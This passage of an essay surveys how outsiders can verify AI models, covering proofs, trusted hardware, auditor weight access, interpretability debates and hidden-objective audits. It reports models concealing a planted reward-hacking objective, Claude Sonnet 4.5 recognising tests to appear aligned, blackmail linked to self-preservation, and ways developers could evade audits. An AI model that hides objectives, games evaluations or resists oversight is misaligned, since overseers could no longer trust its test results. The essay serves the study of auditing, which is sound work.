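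This adds little to the running time, and the chip can run the original floating-point model. The auditor can also send its texts in encrypted form, so that neither side sees the other's secrets and the auditor can reuse the texts. But the method depends on the chip, whose security Peng and colleagues say is based on trust in the vendor and the platform. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues object that only a few companies make these chips, which is a problem when the verifier is a rival state. They expect hardware designed for verification to take six to ten years.

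The third option is to give the weights to an auditor.

| | Zero-knowledge proof | Trusted hardware | Auditor with the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders must trust | The cryptography and the verifier's program | The chip's manufacturer | The auditor |
| Who sees the weights | The developer | The developer | The developer and the auditor |
| Who sees the test texts | The verifier and the developer | The auditor | The auditor |
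| Extra computation | About 50 times in *Sable*, often much more | Little | Whatever the auditor chooses to run |

An auditor with the weights can repeat the measurement, so it doesn't need a proof of computation. More importantly, it can change its plans as it goes. If the pathogen unit misses one text in Finnish, the auditor can try a hundred more that afternoon, train its own dictionary, or search for wordings that fail to activate the unit. A developer could in principle prove the result of each step, but someone would still have to think of the steps, and each would take far longer with a proof. Access to the weights helps most with questions of meaning and coverage, which proofs leave open.

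The auditor still cannot tell from the weights alone whether users receive answers from that model, and the public has to trust the auditor's findings. A commitment can deal with the first problem. The auditor signs a commitment to the weights it examined. Users later pick answers at random, and the developer proves that those weights produced them. Kang and colleagues estimate that 366 such checks without a failure show with 95% confidence that no more than about 1% of answers came from another model. If fewer than about 1% of requests concern pathogens, a developer could send all of them to a different model and probably still pass.

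## Learned features as audit evidence, 2020 to 2026

An auditor who holds a model's weights can measure a unit, switch it off and look for other units without any cryptography. Before most of these methods existed, people working on AI governance had already asked whether the results would justify confidence in the model.

### What auditors wanted in 2020

In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Miles Brundage and colleagues recommended that developers and funders support interpretability research focused on risk assessment and auditing. They expected interpretability to become a key part of audits where AI could harm people's rights or welfare. They also expected that developers would be able to use AI for some purposes only if they could give auditors an adequate intuition for how the model behaves, as was already true in finance.

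Brundage and colleagues wanted an interpretability method to give its user enough insight into how a model makes predictions, and to give explanations that are faithful to the model. Faithfulness is hard to check because there are no known correct explanations to compare against. Anyone who could reliably anticipate a model's behaviour in all circumstances would not need the method. Brundage and colleagues warned that a method used without enough rigour could produce "unjustified trust" by offering clear explanations where none are possible.

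People need different amounts of insight into a model. A regulator may want to understand the model across its full range of inputs, while a member of the public may want to know the reason for one decision. In 2020, the most developed methods explained single predictions by image classifiers, so they were of little use to such a regulator.

Brundage and colleagues thought interpretability mattered less for systems with a long record of good performance. The developer of the hypothetical pathogen unit could not rely on that exception, because good performance on ordinary traffic is weak evidence of how a system handles such rare requests.

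### Trust between competitors

Neel Nanda, then at Anthropic, collected 19 arguments for interpretability research in *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* (2022). The fifth, which is the closest to verification, is that actors who can interpret each other's systems will find it easier to trust one another to behave sensibly, and so to cooperate. The list also includes the arguments that regulators could write better rules if they had tools for auditing models, and that companies might come to see interpreting a model before release as part of due diligence.

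Nanda asked a small discussion group to rate the arguments for interpretability. The general benefit to alignment research came first, auditing a model for deception second, regulation second to last, and cooperation last. Nanda warned that these were off-the-cuff ratings that nobody should take seriously, but they suggest that the researchers in this group thought of interpretability mainly as a way for a developer to learn about its own model.

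Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, doubted that auditing a finished model would achieve much, even for the developer. A model that the audit finds safe would have been safe without it. If the audit finds that the model is dangerous, the developer holds it back, and a less careful company releases a similar one. Shah saw one exception, in which the developer uses its findings to convince everyone else to slow down. This would matter only if people had been uncertain about the danger beforehand, the tools produced evidence that convinced most of them, and the time gained changed the outcome. If each condition had an even chance of holding, independently of the others, the chance of all three holding would be one in eight.

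A year later, Shah added that his comment had undersold auditing. If competitors know that a company examines its models thoroughly, they may worry less that it will release something risky, and so feel less need to race it. He had no firm opinion on how large this effect would be.

This version of the argument requires fewer coincidences, but it depends on what the competitor believes. A company that audits its own model in private and announces a good result gives its rivals no more reason for confidence than any other press release. The audit can calm a race only if rivals can check it or trust someone who has.

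The discussion around Nanda's list also included a disagreement about whether to use interpretability tools during training. Nanda was optimistic about auditing because a model ordinarily gets no feedback on how it represents its thoughts, so it could learn to deceive people in its outputs while its internal activity still revealed the deception. Others thought that a model might learn habits that lead to harmful actions without any deceptive thought at the time. They preferred to use the tools during training to steer it away from deceptive models altogether. Nanda worried that training against a tool would stop the tool from working.

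For an outside auditor, Nanda's worry is the more pressing one. If the developer penalizes the model during training whenever a known "deception" unit fires, training could remove the deception or move it to a part of the network that the unit doesn't read. In both cases, the auditor would see the unit not firing. To tell them apart, the auditor needs both the finished weights and knowledge of what the developer did during training.

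### The case against, and the replies

In 2023 Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who teaches AI safety, published a long critique of nearly every argument on Nanda's list. He mainly criticised enumerative safety, a plan in which researchers list all the features in a model and check the list for dangerous ones. Segerie argued that danger is a property of the whole system, not of single features. If a unit responds to pictures of guns, the system might be dangerous, or it might just be good at recognising guns. Worrying abilities, such as hacking, may depend on many harmless-looking parts and on the system's surroundings. A model can also keep part of its reasoning outside itself, so if it follows instructions from a recipe book, inspecting its weights will not reveal the recipe.

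Segerie also thought there was nearly always a more direct route than interpretability. Auditors were already testing models by talking to them, and interpretability had played no part in finding the prompts that get around GPT's safeguards. He expected that if a company ever announced it had caught a model deceiving people, it would have done so mostly through ordinary prompting. He thought a short public statement about the risks of AI, signed by many experts, had already done more for cooperation than interpretability probably ever would. He also feared, much as Brundage and colleagues had, that interpretability would give people a false sense of control.

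Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, replied that this was the wrong way to judge new science. He argued that nobody could have listed the uses of electricity before anyone knew what it was. Shah, a member of Google DeepMind speaking for himself, saw interpretability as a bet on new abilities that other safety methods could build on, such as checking which topics a model is "thinking about" when it answers. Nanda later wrote that he largely agreed with both replies.

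Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research took a position between the two sides. He thought that explaining models from their smallest parts upwards would have to meet a very ambitious standard to be useful. By his standard, a researcher should be able to pick a part of the model at random and explain about 90% of what training had put into it. An explanation of the whole model might be a thousand times shorter than the model, but for a model with a trillion parameters it would still run to at least 100 million words, or 200,000 pages. Greenblatt estimated that the work on curve detectors, which are some of the best-understood neurons, had explained well under 10% by this measure.

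These replies are good reasons to fund the research, but they don't show that a list of features can certify a model. An auditor has to decide about a particular model now, and the possibility that the science will be useful in unforeseen ways doesn't help much with that decision. Segerie's confidence in ordinary prompting has held up less well, because newer models can often distinguish tests from ordinary use.

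### Access to the weights

Auditors cannot use any of these methods if they can only send questions to a model and read its answers. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) pointed out that, as far as was publicly known, voluntary outside audits of leading commercial models had mostly been limited to this access. They distinguished several levels of access, which the last column applies to the pathogen unit.

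| Access | What the auditor gets | Use in checking the pathogen unit |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Answers to the auditor's own inputs | Find dangerous answers |
| Grey-box | Some internal values, such as activations | See whether the unit fires on new texts |
| De facto white-box | Any analysis of the model, run through an interface that does not let the weights out | Switch the unit off, retrain the model, search for texts that evade the unit |
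| White-box | The weights themselves | The same, on the auditor's own machines |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents and the developer's own test results | Check whether the developer trained against the unit |

One argument for white-box access is that it makes the search for failures more efficient. An auditor with the weights can compute how each small change to an input would affect the output, and use this to guide the search. The search often finds strings that look like nonsense to people but make a model misbehave, and that people would be unlikely to find by hand. Auditors can also set the model's activations directly, without finding a text that produces them, and see whether the model then does something harmful. If it doesn't, the auditor has stronger grounds for confidence, because this method can reach many more internal states than any list of texts would produce.

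Casper and colleagues also argued that a black-box test can only show that a failure exists, by finding an input that causes it. To illustrate how internal evidence could do better, they described an auditor who worries that a model flatters users by tailoring its answers to their politics. With black-box access, the auditor could collect answers that show no flattery, but could never test every question. With access to activations, the auditor could train a classifier to detect whether the user had claimed to be a conservative or a liberal. If no classifier could do this, the model would have no information on which to base that kind of flattery.

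The argument is sound if no classifier could recover the user's politics from the model's activations. In practice, an auditor tries a few kinds of classifier at a few layers, and one that fails may have been too simple. The test is also unlikely to find nothing in a capable language model, because keeping track of what a user has said about their politics is useful for many things besides flattery. The auditor would then know that the information is present but not whether the model uses it to flatter.

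Developers worry that auditors will leak their weights. When Google lobbied the European Union over its AI law in 2021, it claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than direct access to source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues called this unsubstantiated and listed precedents for safe access. The International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries, who visit nuclear sites. Financial auditors see confidential accounts under contracts and laws that punish leaks and conflicts of interest. An AI auditor could work in a secure room at the developer's offices, or write an analysis using a mock version of the model and submit it to be run on the real one.

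The last of these appeals to developers but is weaker in the trustless setting, because the developer's machines would run the analysis. The auditor would need a cryptographic proof that the results came from the right model. An auditor working in a secure room at least controls the session.

By 2024, governments in North America and Europe were calling for audits of AI systems, but Casper and colleagues noted that these calls often did not specify what kind of access auditors should have. Of the documents they reviewed, a NIST report on explanations came closest to covering evidence about a system's internals. Under that report, an explanation should correctly reflect the reason for an output or the system's actual process. Casper and colleagues considered white-box access better suited to producing such explanations, because methods that only vary the inputs often mislead.

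### Guarantees instead of explanations

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a different group of researchers, from universities, companies and non-profit institutes, proposed starting from the safety guarantee. The paper argues that AI systems above some level of risk or capability should meet standards at least as strict as those that already apply to critical infrastructure. It also argues that developers should carry the burden of showing that their systems meet these standards, with evidence that justifies high confidence.

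The approach has three components. A *safety specification* states which outcomes are acceptable, a *world model* describes how the system's outputs affect the world, and a *verifier* produces a certificate that the system meets the specification according to the world model. In its quantitative form, the certificate might establish that

P(the specification is violated | world model, AI system) ≤ ε

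where ε is a level of risk that a regulator has agreed to accept.

For pathogens, the specification might forbid outcomes in which someone obtains a dangerous culture with the model's help. The world model would have to include what people do with the model's answers. This requires more of the developer than the claim about refusals, but it also covers harm that the claim misses. A model could refuse every direct request and still help someone through a series of questions about ordinary laboratory technique, each harmless by itself.

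The guarantee does not refer to any unit inside the model. A verifier could use knowledge of the model's internals to shorten the proof, as in the compact proofs for small transformers, or could treat the model as an untrusted source of proposals and check each one before anyone acts on it. The second approach would not require anyone to understand the model. The hard part is then building an accurate world model, because a proof based on an inaccurate one is as misleading as a proof based on a badly labelled unit. Describing how laboratory advice leads to harm would be far harder than writing a specification for a collision-avoidance system with five inputs.

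### A hidden objective with a known answer

When there is no known answer to check an audit against, researchers can create one. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic trained a language model to have a hidden objective and then asked other researchers to find it (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*).

The objective concerned reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The researchers first trained the model on invented documents about flaws in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these flaws. The model also exploited flaws that were described in the documents but left out of this second stage, which suggested that it had learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models rather than a few specific behaviours. When asked, it did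 not disclose this aim.

Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three had the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective using sparse autoencoders, attempts to provoke revealing behaviour, and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only query the model and did not find the objective.

This exercise is the best evidence so far that access to a model's internals helps auditors, and it fits the argument Casper and colleagues made a year earlier. But the three successful teams had the training data as well as the weights, so it is unclear how much the weights contributed. The data contained the invented documents, and a team that found them would have most of the answer. An outside auditor might get the weights without the data. The exercise also compared only four teams on one model, so differences in skill or luck could explain part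 of the result.

The organisers could mark the teams' answers because they had planted the objective. The exercise is therefore a sound test of the auditors, but it provides no direct evidence about models for sale. Outsiders would need Anthropic's weights to repeat the same investigation, but they can use the method by planting an objective in an open-weight model and inviting others to look for it. Google DeepMind's interpretability team recommends such exercises in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, its late-2025 statement of a new direction, because they directly test whether people understand what is going on inside a model.

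### Units in system cards

Developers usually publish a *system card* that describes the tests they ran on a new model before release. Since 2025, some of these tests have involved the model's internals. The most consequential case in the literature concerns Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025. Google DeepMind's team uses this case as the main example for its new approach.

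When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell unexpectedly to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. The score was therefore weak evidence of how the model would behave in situations it did not recognise as tests.

A team at Anthropic led by Jack Lindsey responded by suppressing the model's awareness of being tested. In its simplest form, the method takes two prompts that differ mainly in whether they look like a test, and subtracts the activations on one from those on the other:

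v = h(test-like prompt) − h(ordinary prompt)

The result is a direction in one layer. While the model runs on the alignment tests, the researchers subtract a multiple of it from the layer's activations:

h ← h − c·v

where c sets the strength of the intervention. With the direction suppressed, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

According to Google DeepMind, the best direction in this audit came from a single pair of prompts. Directions from sparse autoencoders did no better, despite the effort researchers had put into them. The audit therefore needed only a direction that a researcher could make in an afternoon, without a dictionary of learned features.

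The 8% rate is hard to interpret because subtracting a direction may remove the model's awareness of the test and reveal what it would otherwise do, or may disturb the model and cause bad behaviour that would never occur in normal use. Google DeepMind calls this ambiguity a core difficulty for such work. Researchers can check for the second effect by subtracting other directions of the same length that are unrelated to tests. If these also raise the rate to 8%, the increase can't be attributed to removing test awareness. Even if they don't, the true rate in ordinary use could be higher or lower than 8%, because the suppression was only partial and the direction may carry other information too.

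Lindsey's team works for Anthropic, which made Sonnet 4.5, and outsiders cannot reproduce the figure without the model's weights. Other researchers have studied evaluation awareness in open-weight models that they trained to show it. Those studies test whether the method works in general, but not whether Anthropic applied it properly. A team at Google DeepMind, a competitor, cites and accepts the result, which is much weaker support than a replication.

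One reason to believe the figure without a replication is that it made the model look worse. A company that wanted to mislead its readers could have published only the 0%. The same reasoning does not support a reassuring finding, such as a report that a deception unit stayed inactive throughout testing. A reader who distrusts the company has to treat the two kinds of finding differently, even when the same team produced them with the same tools.

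Google DeepMind's team lists further questions of this kind that researchers have investigated in recent models, including whether deceptive behaviour in Claude Opus 4.5 was malicious and whether a drive for self-preservation explained why some models resorted to blackmail. In these cases, researchers were trying to diagnose behaviour that someone had already seen. Internal evidence is most useful for this purpose, because the auditor knows which transcripts to examine and can test a proposed cause by changing it. Diagnosing known behaviour is a more modest use of that evidence than certifying that a model has no such behaviour.

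### The pragmatic and the ambitious programme

Researchers have drawn opposite lessons from this record. Nanda, who now leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, used to hope for a nearly complete explanation of how a network works. In a 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin for the 80,000 Hours podcast (*Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*), he said that the most ambitious version of this project is probably dead and that he saw no realistic prospect of "the kind of robust guarantees that some people want from interpretability".

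His team's statement gives technical reasons. Dictionaries still leave a substantial error that shows no sign of going away. Networks compensate when researchers remove a part, which makes the results of interventions harder to interpret. Modern systems also write out long chains of reasoning, use tools and act over many turns, so explaining one pass through the network explains only a small part of what they do. Models that are interpretable from the start show no sign of becoming efficient enough for use in the largest systems.

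The team therefore chooses problems by starting from a goal that would help the development of powerful AI go well, then finding a *proxy task*, an objective test on today's models that tracks progress towards that goal. If the goal is to evaluate future models honestly, the proxy task might be to suppress a current model's awareness that it is being evaluated. Researchers try the simplest methods first, such as prompting or reading the model's written reasoning, and turn to complicated ones only if these fail. Nanda (2025) summarised the change in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, and again used the Sonnet case to argue that a simple method can outperform a sophisticated one.

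The team came to this view through its own experience. It spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders to reconstruct activations more accurately and with fewer active features. Looking back, its members could not say what a somewhat lower reconstruction error meant for anything they cared about. They learned more from trying the autoencoders on practical tasks, with the mixed results described earlier.

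In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao, who worked on weight-sparse transformers at OpenAI, defends the older goal of fully understanding how neural networks work. He thinks claims that this goal is dead are exaggerated, and points to circuits, including his own, that have become both simpler and more rigorously faithful. He accepts that less ambitious methods may bring benefits sooner, but he still wants full understanding, first because knowing the mechanism makes it much easier to find out what is going on.

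Another critic, in the discussion of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, objected to choosing research by its expected use. He argued that it is nearly impossible to predict how the most important breakthroughs will matter, and that Newton and Darwin could not have planned their work around effects they expected within ten years. Google DeepMind's team regards ambitious work as one bet among several and does not claim it should stop, but thinks an additional researcher will usually achieve more by the pragmatic route.

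The value of a pragmatic audit, like that of a medical test, depends on how often it has caught the problem in cases where the answer was known. An auditor can use it without understanding why it works. It provides reasonable assurance if the new case resembles the old ones, but little protection against a developer or a model that behaves in a new way. Full understanding would not have this limit, because an auditor could work out what the model would do on inputs that nobody had tried. At present, Gao's approach offers this only for small models on simple tasks, and the models people want audited are thousands of times larger.

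The pragmatic preference for simple methods favors reading a model's written reasoning, which takes almost no effort, but that reasoning may not be what produced the answer. *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026), from a group at Oxford, cautions that such explanations are not reliable proxies for what happens inside the model and concludes that deeper mechanistic verification is needed. It also acknowledges that neither neurons nor dictionary features are fully satisfactory units for this verification.

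### Proving that something is absent

In nearly every success described here, researchers found something: the teams found a planted objective, and Lindsey's team found a direction that masked bad behaviour. But a regulator usually wants to know that something is absent, such as a hidden objective or a way to get instructions for culturing pathogens.

A search that finds nothing is only as informative as the search was likely to succeed. Suppose that, before the audit, there is a probability p that the model has a hidden objective, and that the audit would find such an objective with probability d. Suppose also that the audit never raises a false alarm. After a clean result, the probability that the objective is there is

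p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

With p at 10%, the formula gives the following values:

| Chance that the audit would find it (d) | Remaining probability after a clean audit |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 37% | 6.5% |
| 75% | 2.7% |
| 99% | 0.1% |

Hidden-objective exercises are valuable because they can be used to estimate d. The estimate is still very rough. All three teams that had the weights and the training data succeeded. Even if these had been independent trials, d could be as low as 37% at the 95% confidence level, because a method that finds the objective 37% of the time would succeed in all three trials about once in twenty. The trials were not fully independent, because all three teams studied the same model. Supporting a value of 99% would require about 300 different planted objectives, all of them found.

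Even that figure would apply only to objectives like the planted ones, which the organisers of an exercise choose to be hard but fair to find. A dishonest developer wants an objective that nobody can find, and can run the known audit methods on its own model until they no longer detect anything. Cryptographers have proved that someone who trains certain kinds of model can hide a behaviour so well that no feasible inspection will reveal it.

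A search for deception can fail even when the model is not hiding anything, because a model with no occasion to deceive during the audit may have no active unit for deception. Segerie quotes Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, who makes a similar argument using the example of a cleaning robot in a factory. The robot has no plan for what to do in a jungle, but it will do something if it finds itself in one. In the same way, a model might act on an opportunity to seize power without ever having represented a plan to do so. Inspecting its activations beforehand would find no such plan.

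A feature's absence from a dictionary is even weaker evidence, because dictionaries miss many of a model's features. Finding only one entry for pathogens among millions would not show that the model has only one representation of them.

To test for dangerous knowledge more directly, Casper and colleagues suggest retraining the model slightly and checking whether the knowledge returns. Several groups have found that fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples can undo most of a language model's safety training. If a developer claims that its model does not know how to culture a pathogen, the auditor can train it briefly on related material and then test it. If the ability returns after far less training than a model without the knowledge would need, the model already had the knowledge, regardless of the unit's activation. If the ability does not return, the auditor has better evidence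 of absence than an inactive unit provides, and can report how much retraining was tried.

This works for knowledge because an auditor can recognise correct instructions when the model produces them. Auditors have no equally clear test for a hidden objective. Retraining might remove the objective instead of exposing it, and a model that then behaves well would look the same as one that never had it.
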